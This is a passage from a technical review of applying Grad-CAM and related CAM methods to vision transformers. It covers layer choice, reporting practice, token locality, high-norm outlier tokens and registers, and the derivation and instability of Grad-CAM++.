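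A user who chooses an earlier block should also tap the block's output instead of the LayerNorm. A tap on the LayerNorm misses what the residual connection carries, as does a tap on the convolutional branch inside a ResNet block. This does no harm in block 12, where the patch tokens on the residual path never reach the classifier, but in block 6 that path carries every patch token on to blocks 7 to 12.

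The library can also average maps from several layers, which its documentation suggests for users who aren't sure which layer will work best. The average weights evidence unequally. If all the tapped layers are block outputs, what the class token takes up in block 12 is counted once for every tapped layer, but an update in block 6 is counted only for layers tapped before block 6.

### Swin and other pooled models

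Swin averages its final tokens, so all of them receive a gradient. The original CAM algebra applies to the array being averaged, which is the output of a final LayerNorm. The pytorch-gradcam tutorial takes its activations from this LayerNorm.

The library's documentation instead lists the first LayerNorm of Swin's last block, matching its advice for ViT. Swin doesn't have the zero-gradient problem that this choice avoids in ViT, and using this layer creates a bottleneck problem that the final LayerNorm doesn't have. Swin's patch tokens reach the pooling through the residual connection as well as through attention. If one position adds 5 to the logit through the residual connection and 1 through the attention branch, a map computed at the first LayerNorm can account only for the 1. For a pooled transformer, the final LayerNorm is better on both coverage and linearity.

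The same reasoning applies to a ViT that averages its patch tokens, but the position of LayerNorm matters. If LayerNorm comes before the average, the path from its output to the logit is exactly linear, as in Swin. If it comes after, the gradient at the last block's output is still the same at every position, since each token contributes equally to the mean. However, the division inside LayerNorm makes the path nonlinear, so the gradient describes the logit accurately only near the actual activations.

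### Six tensors and two kinds of weight

Wall and colleagues identify six tensors in a transformer block that could serve as the feature map. The last column below applies to a ViT with a class-token head and follows from the equations for block 12.

| Tensor | Size in ViT-B/16 | Gradient in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the first LayerNorm | 197×768 | non-zero for patches |
| Attention matrix | 197×197 per head | non-zero only in the class token's row |
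| Output of each attention head | 197×64 per head | zero for patches |
| Tokens after the second LayerNorm | 197×768 | zero for patches |
| MLP output | 197×768 | zero for patches |
| Block output, after the residual addition | 197×768 | zero for patches |

Unlike the rest, the attention matrix records how strongly tokens attend to each other rather than what they contain. Chefer and colleagues used it for their baseline, treating the heads as channels. A later section covers methods built on the attention matrix.

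Wall and colleagues describe the tokens after the first LayerNorm as free of context from other patches, because attention comes afterwards. That is true only in block 1. By block 12, the tokens at this point have been through eleven rounds of attention, so there is no special reason to consider them local. (The next section covers whether tokens do stay local.) Wall and colleagues also expect the tensors from the second half of the block to have weaker spatial fidelity. The block output has better coverage than the other five tensors in every block except the last, because it is the only one that includes the residual path.

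After picking a tensor, the user has to pick the gradients that determine the channel weights. One option is to average over the 196 patch tokens, which is closest to the original Grad-CAM:

αₖ = (1/196) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Fₖ(i),

where Fₖ(i) is channel k of patch token i. The alternative is to use the gradient at the class token alone,

αₖ = ∂S/∂Fₖ(CLS),

and apply it to the patch tokens. This avoids the blank map at the end of the network, but it changes the meaning of the result. The weight measures how the logit responds to the *class token's* channel k, and the map multiplies it by the patches' values of channel k. Suppose the class token's gradients in two channels are 2 and −1, and two final patch tokens hold (1, 0) and (0, 1). The map is 2 and −1, or 2 and 0 after the ReLU, so the first patch is bright. Yet one could replace both patch tokens with any other values and the logit would stay the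 same.

*Token-CAM*, a method in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), applies the classifier's weights to the patch tokens after the final LayerNorm, where those weights are also the class token's gradient. The stated reason for choosing this layer is that the classifier directly uses its feature space, but a class-token head uses only the class token's vector, not the patches'. The value at each patch is the logit, without the constant term, that the classifier would give if that patch's vector replaced the class token's. The resulting map may be useful for showing where dog-like vectors are, for example, but it doesn't divide the logit the model actually computed among the patches.

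If a tensor has several heads, the program must also sum them, either before or after the ReLU. If two heads give a patch values of 3 and −2, summing first gives 1, while applying the ReLU first gives 3.

Wall and colleagues showed the effect of these choices on one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which a ViT-B/16 classified correctly. They drew maps for all six tensors with both kinds of weight, and added the class token's raw attention. This gave 13 maps for each of the 12 blocks, or 156 in total. Some concentrated on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost like the dog's negative. Maps from intermediate blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last. By the argument above, four of the 156 should be blank: the last-block maps that apply patch-averaged gradients to the head outputs, the second LayerNorm, the MLP output and the block output. That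 leaves 152 candidate maps for a single prediction.

This single photograph shows how much freedom an author has, but it can't establish how often the maps disagree, and Wall and colleagues don't present it as a benchmark. The library adds to this freedom with two smoothing options. One averages over flipped and brightened or darkened copies of the image, which centres the map better on the object, according to the documentation. The other keeps only the dominant pattern in the weighted activations. An author who tries a few layers and settings and prints the most convincing result has selected for plausibility, and in Draelos and Carin's comparison the more plausible map was the less accurate one.

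### How 175 papers described their maps

Wall and colleagues then examined how researchers handle these choices in practice. In April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those available from the Computer Vision Foundation's open-access repository, the proceedings of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, or the journal *IEEE Access*, which left about 550 candidates. They screened these by hand for papers that actually applied Grad-CAM or a relative such as LayerCAM or Score-CAM to a transformer, and added earlier works those papers had relied on to adapt the method. They read all 175 papers in the final set and sorted them by how each supported its use of the method.

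| Support for using the method on a transformer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited only Grad-CAM or other methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Justified an adaptation, or cited one as the basis for the maps | 26 | 15% |
| Cited work containing an adaptation, without stating that they used it | 18 | 10% |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| Cited nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

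Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own adaptation and 13 reused an existing one. Eight of the latter used the adaptation from ALBEF, a model for images and text, and three used the one from Chefer and colleagues. One paper used the adaptation from CLIP-ES, and another used one from a visual question-answering method. No other paper in the set used the remaining nine adaptations, so the field has no standard version.

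Of the 13 original adaptations, six use token features and seven use attention maps, but Wall and colleagues couldn't determine the exact tensor for five of them. One of these five, for a lung nodule classifier, averages gradients over the channels to get one weight per token, then sums the weighted tokens. As written, that formula produces one value per channel and none per position, so the heatmap must have been computed in some other way that the paper doesn't explain.

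Citing the library doesn't identify the layer either, because users choose the layer themselves. For both ViT and Swin, the library's documentation recommends a different layer from its tutorial.

Most of the papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations, 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and 23 built them into a working system, for example to produce a first outline of an object that later steps refine. In those 23, a choice the paper doesn't describe affects the system's output as well as the reader's impression of it.

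The audit is limited to a few publication venues, its sorting required judgement, and some authors may have published code that supplies details missing from their papers. It also counts Swin and hybrids of convolutional networks and transformers as vision transformers. If a Swin model's activations are taken just before pooling, the original CAM derivation provides most of the justification needed. But Wall and colleagues classed only 10 of the 175 papers as using hybrids and labelled only a handful of models as Swin, so such cases can't explain much of the 58%. More importantly, they assessed descriptions and didn't test whether any map was faithful. A paper in the first row may contain a good heatmap even though readers can't find out which of the many possible heatmaps it is.

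### What a paper needs to report

Wall and colleagues ask authors to specify the tensor, the number they differentiated, the treatment of extra tokens, and the steps that turn token values into an image. With the details that matter for coverage, the list becomes:

- **Model:** its name, the image and patch sizes, and whether the classifier uses a class token, an average of the patch tokens, or something else.
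- **Tensor:** the block number and the exact point in the block, including whether it comes before or after LayerNorm and the residual addition.
- **Grid:** which tokens the authors removed, and how they arranged the rest if not in reading order.
- **Target:** the class, whether it is the predicted or the true one, and whether the gradient starts from the logit or the probability.
- **Weights:** the CAM method, and whether its gradients come from the patch tokens, the class token or both.
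- **Combination:** how the authors combined heads or layers, and whether they did so before or after the ReLU.
- **Display:** the interpolation, the normalisation and any smoothing.

A citation can replace some of these items if the cited work specifies them and the citing paper states that it followed that work. The original Grad-CAM paper can't serve this purpose for a transformer because it doesn't cover tokens. Wall and colleagues also want the wording of a claim to match the tensor. By that standard, the caption of a map from block 12 of ViT-B/16 should describe what the class token received from the patches in the last block, not "where the model looked".

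The full description fits in a caption: "We applied Grad-CAM to the predicted class's logit in a ViT-B/16 with a class-token head and 224×224 input, using the first LayerNorm of block 12. We removed the class token and averaged gradients over the 196 patch tokens. We then applied ReLU, scaled the map to 0–1, and enlarged it with bilinear interpolation, without smoothing."

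## Whether a token still describes its own patch

Researchers disagree about whether the location assumption holds in a ViT. *GETAM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that self-attention makes every position in a ViT encode the entire image, and showed CAM heatmaps from a ViT that missed the object. If this were right, the location assumption would fail at every layer. But a misplaced heatmap can have other causes, such as a tap with no path to the classifier, so measuring what individual tokens contain is the better test.

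### What attention mixes and residual connections keep

Attention can mix all the patches from the first block onwards, but position embeddings let it learn to favour nearby patches, and residual connections add each token's earlier content back to the attention output.

Suppose two patches hold 4 and 0 in one channel, and each block adds the average of the two to both. After one block they hold 6 and 2, after two 10 and 6, and after three 18 and 14. The difference is still 4, so the channel still shows which patch had the pattern. But the second patch, which never had it, now holds 78% of the first patch's value, so a heatmap divided by its maximum would colour both.

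Trained vision transformers attend to some patches more than others. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) measured the average distance over which each head attends, using 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended nearby and others across the image, while in the highest layers every head attended across the image. The larger ViTs learned the local heads when trained on Google's very large JFT-300M dataset, but not when trained on ImageNet alone.

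Raghu and colleagues also compared the size of each token's residual part with the size of its update. In the second half of the network, the residual part dominated for patch tokens. Late blocks therefore attend globally but change the patch tokens relatively little. Gradients back to the pixels were consistent with this. A token depended strongly on its own patch after the residual addition, but the attention output before the addition depended on it far less. This gives CAM users a reason to prefer a block's output over its attention output. The first LayerNorm of the next block is equally good in this respect, because it processes each token separately.

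### How local convolutional networks are

Convolutional networks also mix information across the image, but layer by layer. Three 3×3 convolutions in a row give each output a 7×7 receptive field (*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, 2021), and deep networks stack many more. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of this field roughly like a Gaussian curve, so the *effective* receptive field is only a fraction of the theoretical one.

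*FFNet* (2024) compared effective receptive fields by the share of the image area that accounts for a given share of the total influence on a central output:

| Model | Area with 50% of the influence | Area with 99% of the influence |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| Swin-B | 3.6% | 41.4% |
| DeiT-B, a plain ViT | 24.5% | 98.3% |

DeiT-B's outputs depend on nearly the whole image, but not evenly, since an even spread would put half the influence in 50% of the area. ConvNeXt-B's outputs depend on well over half the image. The low figures for Swin-B probably don't carry over to ordinary use, because they come from maps of 1,024×1,024 pixels. At that size, Swin's last grid has 32×32 positions, and a 7×7 window covers a small part of it. At 224×224 pixels, a single window covers the whole grid.

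### Comparing tokens with image positions

A receptive field shows which pixels influence a token, but not what the token represents. To investigate that, Raghu and colleagues compared single tokens from the final block with the input patches at every position. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two representations of the same set of images. CKA is high if pairs of images that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other.

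In ViTs with a class token, interior tokens were most similar to the patch at their own position. Tokens at the edge of the image also resembled other edge patches. In ResNet's final feature map, each position resembled a broad area of the image. By this measure, the location assumption holds better in a ViT than in a ResNet, which Grad-CAM users usually trust.

The result depends on how the model classifies. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with average pooling instead of a class token, its final tokens were much less localised. They also trained linear classifiers on single tokens, using ten images per class. For the pooled ViT, a classifier on one last-layer token was about as accurate as one on the average of all the tokens, while classifiers on single patch tokens from the class-token ViT did poorly. Pooling uses every final token to compute the class score, so training can push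 object information into all of them. This doesn't happen to the final patch tokens of a class-token ViT, because the class score doesn't depend on them.

A pooled transformer satisfies the bottleneck assumption and has a linear path to the logit, but the values on its final grid may give little information about where in the image the evidence was.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, reached a different conclusion about the last layer. They found that most individual channels inside the MLPs of ViT-B/16 stayed local, even in deep layers. On a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, one layer-5 channel was active on the gravel and inactive on the lizard. This changed in the last layer, where a channel that responded to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image.

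Ghiasi and colleagues then applied the model's classifier, which was trained on the class token, to one final patch token at a time. Without retraining, it averaged 75.75% accuracy across patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one, compared with 84.20% for the full model. They concluded that the last layer works like a learned form of average pooling.

The two findings are partly compatible, since a token's 768 numbers can encode both some information about its own patch and the class of the whole image. But Raghu and colleagues also tried to predict the class from single tokens and had little success. They used ViT-B/32 and newly trained classifiers, so differences in the model or the test may explain the conflict.

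The dispute matters most for CAM methods that use the final patch tokens, such as Token-CAM. Most methods instead read activations at the first LayerNorm of block 12, before the mixing that Ghiasi and colleagues describe. Another of their experiments gives some support for this choice. They kept the class token and the patches apart until block 12, and the network still classified 78.61% of images correctly. The last block can therefore gather most of what the classifier needs, although the unmodified network may gather much of it earlier.

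### High-norm tokens in the background

Some tokens lose their local content well before the last layer. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports such tokens in DINOv2, a ViT that Meta trained on images without labels. These tokens had unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. The outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

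Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to predict various things from a single token:

| Prediction from one token | Normal tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Its position in the grid | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| The pixels of its patch | error of 18.38 | error of 25.23 |
| The ImageNet class | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| The model of an aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |
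| The model of a car | 10.8% correct | 85.2% correct |

An outlier token on a patch of sky thus contains less information about the sky than a normal token would, and often much more about the aircraft. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

CAM multiplies channel values by weights, so a token with a very large norm can produce a very large value. If the patches on a dog score 2 and an outlier in the background scores 20, dividing by the maximum reduces the dog patches to 0.1 and leaves one bright spot on the background. If the outlier's score is negative, the ReLU removes it and the viewer sees nothing unusual. Taking activations after LayerNorm makes token norms similar, which can dim the spot, but the outlier's value still doesn't describe the patch beneath it.

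Outliers can also distort the rest of the map. The class token gives them a large share of its attention, and at the last block's first LayerNorm the gradient for a patch tends to grow with that share. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all patches, so a few outliers could largely determine the weights it applies to the dog's patches. These effects follow from the formula; Darcet and colleagues studied token norms and attention maps but not Grad-CAM.

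Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, a replication by Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), reports that smaller models can also have them. Outliers appeared in the small version of DeiT-III, trained with labels, and the base version of OpenCLIP, trained with captions. They were again worse than normal tokens for reconstructing pixels and better for predicting the class. In OpenCLIP-B, class accuracy was 69.48% from outliers and 59.22% from normal tokens. The loss of position information was less consistent. In OpenCLIP-B, predictions of a token's exact position were correct slightly more often for outliers than for normal tokens, though the average error was larger for outliers.

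Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that DINOv2-L's attention map can have a bright spot at a token with an ordinary norm, so checking norms alone will miss some of the tokens that receive unusual attention. In Swin-S, the tokens with the largest norms formed coherent regions instead of isolated spots, and they were slightly better than the others for reconstructing pixels.

### Registers, with and without retraining

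Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by adding *registers*, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. One register was enough to clear the visible spots, but they used four in their main experiments. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III and rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. Code that builds a CAM grid has to remove the registers along with the class token.

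*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) adds a register to a finished model, because retraining takes a lot of compute. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, outliers appeared after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on them. The method adds a blank token, copies each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and sets the neurons to zero on every other token. The outliers then form on the added token. OpenCLIP's accuracy without task-specific training stayed at 71.3%, but deleting the activations instead of moving them lowered it by about 20%, so the network depends on some token carrying them.

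The same technique provides the strongest evidence that outliers lose their local content. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues moved outliers onto patches that contained misleading text, such as the wrong name written across an object. This reduced how often the text fooled the CLIP model from 50.5% of cases to 7.5%. Replacing the text with a plain colour reduced it to 7.6%, so making a token an outlier had almost the same effect as erasing its patch.

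However, registers don't guarantee a faithful map. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They restricted the class token's last attention step to either patches or registers and compared each result with the normal output. In the small and base models, the patches alone reproduced the output almost perfectly. In the large and giant models they did not, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer than the patches did. Evidence that would have appeared as spots on the background is now in tokens that the heatmap doesn't show, so the map looks cleaner but covers less of what the classifier used.

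### Background tokens that describe the object

Lost locality also has signs other than high norms. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found the patch token most similar to the class token in each image and checked whether it fell inside the object's box. It did in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 41.5% for a ViT with registers, so registers didn't fix the problem. The figure for a ResNet was 68.4%, though the comparison somewhat favours the ResNet because its substitute for the class token is the average of the positions it is compared with.

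In a second test, Shi and colleagues removed patches from the input image of a ViT-B/16, starting with those whose tokens were most similar to the class token. Removing more than half of the patches this way did not reduce accuracy, but removing the least similar patches first reduced it sharply. The background tokens resembled the class token even though the classifier didn't need the pixels beneath them, which suggests that their content came from the object. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller ViT raised the share of hits inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

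A map that scores final patch tokens with the class token's weights is likely to have the same bias. It also relies on channels that can behave differently in the two kinds of token. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that class and patch tokens share fewer of their largest channels in deeper layers. One channel late in a DINOv2 model had large values in patch tokens but almost none in the class token. A gradient taken at the class token may therefore be a poor guide to what the same channel means in a patch.

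In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) tested pooled models by applying the classifier to each position of the final grid. He counted the images in which at least one position outside the object's box predicted the object's class, then hid the object and counted again.

| Model | Object visible | Object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
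| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT, which combines convolution and attention | 90.3% | 37.9% |

Hiding the object lowered the figure by more than 50 percentage points in Swin and MaxViT, so many background positions must have received their evidence from the object rather than from the background itself. The count is generous, because a single position just outside the box is enough. The figure also fell by 31 points in EfficientNet and 21 in ConvNeXt, so convolutional networks have the same problem to a lesser degree.

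Swin's CAM still sums exactly to the logit, but it divides the logit among grid positions, not among regions of the photograph. A user who sees heat on the background can repeat Karjauv's test on that image by hiding the object. If the heat disappears, it probably came from the object.

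## Weighting by gradients: Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

Each position in each channel of the grid has an activation A and a gradient g of the logit. Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM differ from Grad-CAM only in how they combine the two. All three rely on the ReLU at the end of a convolutional layer to keep A non-negative. Transformer features can be negative, so the same formulas can produce very large weights or discard evidence for the class.

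### What averaging the gradients loses

HiResCAM multiplies each activation A by its own gradient g. It is a useful point of comparison because, if the logit is a linear function of the feature map, each product g·A is exactly that activation's contribution to the logit.

Grad-CAM averages g over the grid before multiplying. If ḡ and Ā are a channel's mean gradient and mean activation, and Z is the number of positions, then

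Σᵢ g(i)·A(i) = Z·ḡ·Ā + Σᵢ (g(i) − ḡ)·(A(i) − Ā).

The left side is the channel's total contribution, but the channel's total in Grad-CAM's map is only Z·ḡ·Ā. The remaining sum is zero if the gradient is the same everywhere, as it is with a pooled head. It is large if the network relies on the channel mainly where its values are high, or mainly where they are low.

Suppose a channel has activations 4, −2, −1 and −0.9 and gradients 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 0.8, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.09, and the channel's contribution is their sum, 0.41. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by the mean gradient, 0.125, which gives 0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and −0.1125. These add up to 0.0125, about 3% of the channel's contribution.

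Averaging is a particular problem in object detection, where a network scores each object separately. A channel that responds to dogs has only one average weight, so a heatmap for one dog can also highlight another dog. *Spatial Sensitive Grad CAM* (Yamauchi, 2024) addresses this by multiplying each weighted channel by a "space map" of how much each position matters.

### The derivation of Grad-CAM++

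Averaging the gradients also makes small objects look less important than large ones, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to correct. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small dog, and a different channel responds to each. On a 4×4 grid, the large dog's channel has a value of 1 at four positions, and the small dog's channel has a value of 1 at one position. The gradient is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 4/16 and 1/16, so the small dog is a quarter as bright. Dividing the sum of each channel's gradients by its number of active positions, instead of by 16, would give both channels a weight of 1.

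To find suitable coefficients for real feature maps, the derivation starts from two equations:

Y = Σₖ wₖ · Σᵢ Aₖ(i)

wₖ = Σᵢ αₖ(i) · ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(i)).

The class score Y is thus a weighted sum of the channel totals, and each channel's weight is a weighted sum of its positive gradients. Chattopadhyay and colleagues substituted the expression for wₖ into the equation for Y, left out the ReLU, and differentiated twice with respect to a single activation while treating α as constant. Solving for α gives

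α = Y″ / (2Y″ + ΣA · Y‴),

where Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives of Y with respect to that activation, and ΣA is the channel's total.

If Y were the logit S, this formula would give 0/0 in a ReLU network. The logit there is piecewise linear, so its second and third derivatives are zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore set Y = exp(S). With the second derivative of S equal to zero, each differentiation simply multiplies Y by g, so Y″ = g²Y and Y‴ = g³Y. The formula becomes

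α = g² / (2g² + g³·ΣA) = 1 / (2 + g·ΣA).

A program can compute this from first derivatives alone. In a transformer, however, softmax, LayerNorm and GELU can give S a non-zero second derivative. Y″ is then exactly (g² + S″)·Y, and the shortcut omits the S″ term.

Even for the two dogs, the formula only partly achieves its aim. The weights are 4/(2 + 4) ≈ 0.67 and 1/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.33, so the small dog is half as bright as the large one. If the gradients are 0.01 instead of 1, the weights are about 0.0196 and 0.0050, and the small dog is back to about a quarter as bright. The correction has little effect when g·ΣA is small compared with the 2 in the denominator.

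### Why Grad-CAM++ is nearly Grad-CAM with positive gradients

Lerma and Lucas found several errors in the derivation. The equation for Y can't determine the coefficients, because it is a single equation with one unknown for every activation, or 14·14·512 = 100,352 unknowns in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. The derivation also wrongly treats the coefficients as constant, when they depend on the activations. They compare this step to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with α held constant, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x.

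The derivation also leaves out the derivatives that involve two different activations. Because it relies on second and third derivatives, adding a linear function of the activations to Y leaves α unchanged, even though the new score requires different coefficients. The exponential is also arbitrary, since setting Y = exp(λS) for any positive λ gives α = 1/(2 + λ·g·ΣA), and there is no reason in the derivation to choose λ = 1.

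In the three-channel example from the discussion of linear heads, the Grad-CAM++ weights don't satisfy the equation they were derived from. With Y = exp(S), the weights are 0.375Y, 0 and 0.5Y, and the channel totals are 8, 8 and 4. The weighted sum is 5Y, but it should be Y.

A formula with a faulty derivation could still work well, so Lerma and Lucas also examined how Grad-CAM++ behaves on VGG-16. For one sample image, most coefficients were between about 0.48 and 0.53, and the results were similar for 10,000 other photographs. If every coefficient is 1/2, Grad-CAM++ is the same, up to a constant factor, as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM⁺. They found that some programs labelled "Grad-CAM" compute Grad-CAM⁺ instead, which is another reason for authors to state their formula.

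To compare the three methods, Lerma and Lucas multiplied each image by its heatmap, which darkens the regions that the map marks as unimportant, and ran the network on the result. They used 4,219 images for which the network had given the right class a probability above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the class kept a higher probability with the first method's map:

| Comparison | Gradient of the logit | Gradient of the probability |
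|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM⁺ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM⁺ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM therefore comes from dropping negative gradients, and the elaborate coefficients add little. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had also found that Grad-CAM++ performed much worse when it included negative gradients. However, the test favours maps that cover a large area, because they leave more of the image visible.

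Dropping negative gradients makes it harder to tell which class a heatmap marks when a picture contains several kinds of object. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, which introduced XGrad-CAM, using 100 photographs that each contained exactly two classes. They multiplied each heatmap by a more detailed pixel-level explanation and asked five people which class the result marked. The success rate was about 71% for Grad-CAM and 31% for Grad-CAM++. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM++ ignores channels that count against "dog", which help to darken a cat in the same picture. This problem could easily go unnoticed in Lerma and Lucas's test, because ImageNet photographs usually show a single kind of object.

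### Negative channel totals

With rectified features, ΣA can't be negative, so g·ΣA is negative only where the gradient g is negative. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so every coefficient it uses is between 0 and 1/2. Lerma and Lucas found coefficients as extreme as −1.4 million and 559,000, but if the features are rectified, those coefficients occur where the gradient is negative, and the ReLU multiplies them by zero.

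Signed features remove this protection. A channel can then have a negative total and still have positive gradients:

| g | ΣA | 2 + g·ΣA | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 6 | 3.98 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | −6 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.34 | −6 | −0.04 | −25 |

Changing the sign of the total makes the coefficient 200 times as large. Increasing the gradient by 0.01 then changes the coefficient from 50 to −25, which reverses that gradient's influence on the map.

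Typical code does little to prevent this. The notebook *4.3 Grad CAM PP* computes 1/(2 + g·ΣA) directly. *Grad-CAM++ in PyTorch*, a tutorial by abhishekingle662, uses the longer form with g² and g³, and replaces the denominator only when it is exactly zero. For g = 0.33 and ΣA = −6, that denominator is about 0.002, so the code keeps the coefficient of 50. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) likewise concludes that Grad-CAM++'s ratios and cut-offs can make its map change abruptly after a small change to the image or the network.

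### The stability test on eight networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found this kind of instability in practice in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. Grad-CAM++ had been far less stable than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 in their benchmark of explanation methods, so they reran both on 100 images to check for a programming error. They tried three small changes to each image and recorded the *max-sensitivity*, which measures the largest resulting change in the heatmap and is low for a stable method.

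| Network | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, worst image | Constant Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0.5 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 523 | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.6 | 0 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 1.7 | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 11.5 | 78 |
| MobileViT | 0.20 (0.23) | 0.22 (0.25) | 1.7 | 0 |
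| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 23,000 | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 (1.48) | 0.84 (1.94) | 70 | 10 |

(PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT are transformers or hybrids that end in a spatial grid without a class token, as Swin and MaxViT do.)

On ViT-B/16, the median for Grad-CAM++ was about eight times Grad-CAM's, and a few extreme images pushed the mean much higher. The absolute values depend on the program used. Grad-CAM's mean on this model was 0.27 in the rerun but 1.94 in the main benchmark, which used the grad-cam library. Grad-CAM++ was far less stable than Grad-CAM in both runs.

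Nishankar and colleagues attribute the instability to softmax attention. They argue that global attention couples all the tokens, so the sum in the denominator of the higher-derivative formula has many terms of varying sign and can bring the denominator close to zero. They say the sum has only a few terms and stays small when attention is restricted to windows.

The formula doesn't support this explanation. It sums over the activations at every position in the channel, whatever kind of attention the network uses. The third derivative is the same in every term, so the terms can differ in sign only if the activations do. In Swin-B, the tapped layer comes after all the attention, and the last stage's single window covers the whole grid.

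The results also suggest that the rerun didn't use higher derivatives of the logit. ResNet-50 and Swin-B have a pooled linear head, so the formula would give 0/0 if Y were the logit, as Nishankar and colleagues define it. Yet Grad-CAM++ produced a usable map for all 100 images on both networks. The rerun probably used the shortcut 1/(2 + g·ΣA), which Lerma and Lucas found in most implementations. When the gradient is positive, the shortcut's denominator can be zero only if ΣA is negative.

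Attention still affects α = 1/(2 + g·ΣA), because it makes the gradients uneven across patches. Suppose a channel has a mean of −0.1 over 196 patches, so ΣA = −19.6, and its gradients add up to 0.2. If the gradient is the same at every patch, g·ΣA is −0.02 and α is 0.505. If one patch receives half of the total gradient, g·ΣA at that patch is 0.1·(−19.6) = −1.96, and α is 25. ViT-B/16 has 196·768 = 150,528 of these denominators per image, so even a rare near-zero value can affect many heatmaps.

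Swin-B is stable because its pooled head gives a channel the same gradient at every position. For a channel with classifier weight w, that gradient is w/Z, so g·ΣA equals w·mean(A), which is the channel's contribution to the logit. The denominator reaches zero only if a channel with a positive weight lowers the logit by 2 on its own, which is unlikely when 1,024 channels contribute to the logit. Typical contributions are much smaller than 2, so α stays close to 1/2.

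Pooling doesn't guarantee a usable map, though, since Grad-CAM++ gave constant maps for 78 of the 100 images on MaxViT-S. Near-zero denominators may contribute, but discarding negative gradients could produce constant maps by itself. Suppose two channels have weights of 1 and −2 and activations of −1 and −3 at some position. Their contributions, −1 and 6, sum to 5, so the position supports the class. Grad-CAM++ discards the channel with the negative weight, which leaves a negative value that the final ReLU sets to zero. If this happens at every position, the map is blank. EfficientViT must have a further problem, because Grad-CAM is unstable on it too.

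Nishankar and colleagues didn't report the gradients or channel totals, so the role of the signs is only inferred from the formula. Replacing α with 1/2 would test this inference. If the extreme values on ViT-B/16 disappeared, the denominator would be their cause. If MaxViT-S still gave blank maps, the cause of those would be the discarded gradients.

### XGrad-CAM and its two axioms

Fu and colleagues derived XGrad-CAM from two properties that they thought any CAM map should have. *Sensitivity* requires the heat that a channel adds to the map, summed over all positions, to equal the fall in the logit when that channel becomes zero. *Conservation* requires the whole map to add up to the logit. Both refer to the map before the final ReLU:

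Sensitivity: S(A) − S(A without channel k) = Σᵢ wₖ·Aₖ(i)

Conservation: S(A) = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ(i).

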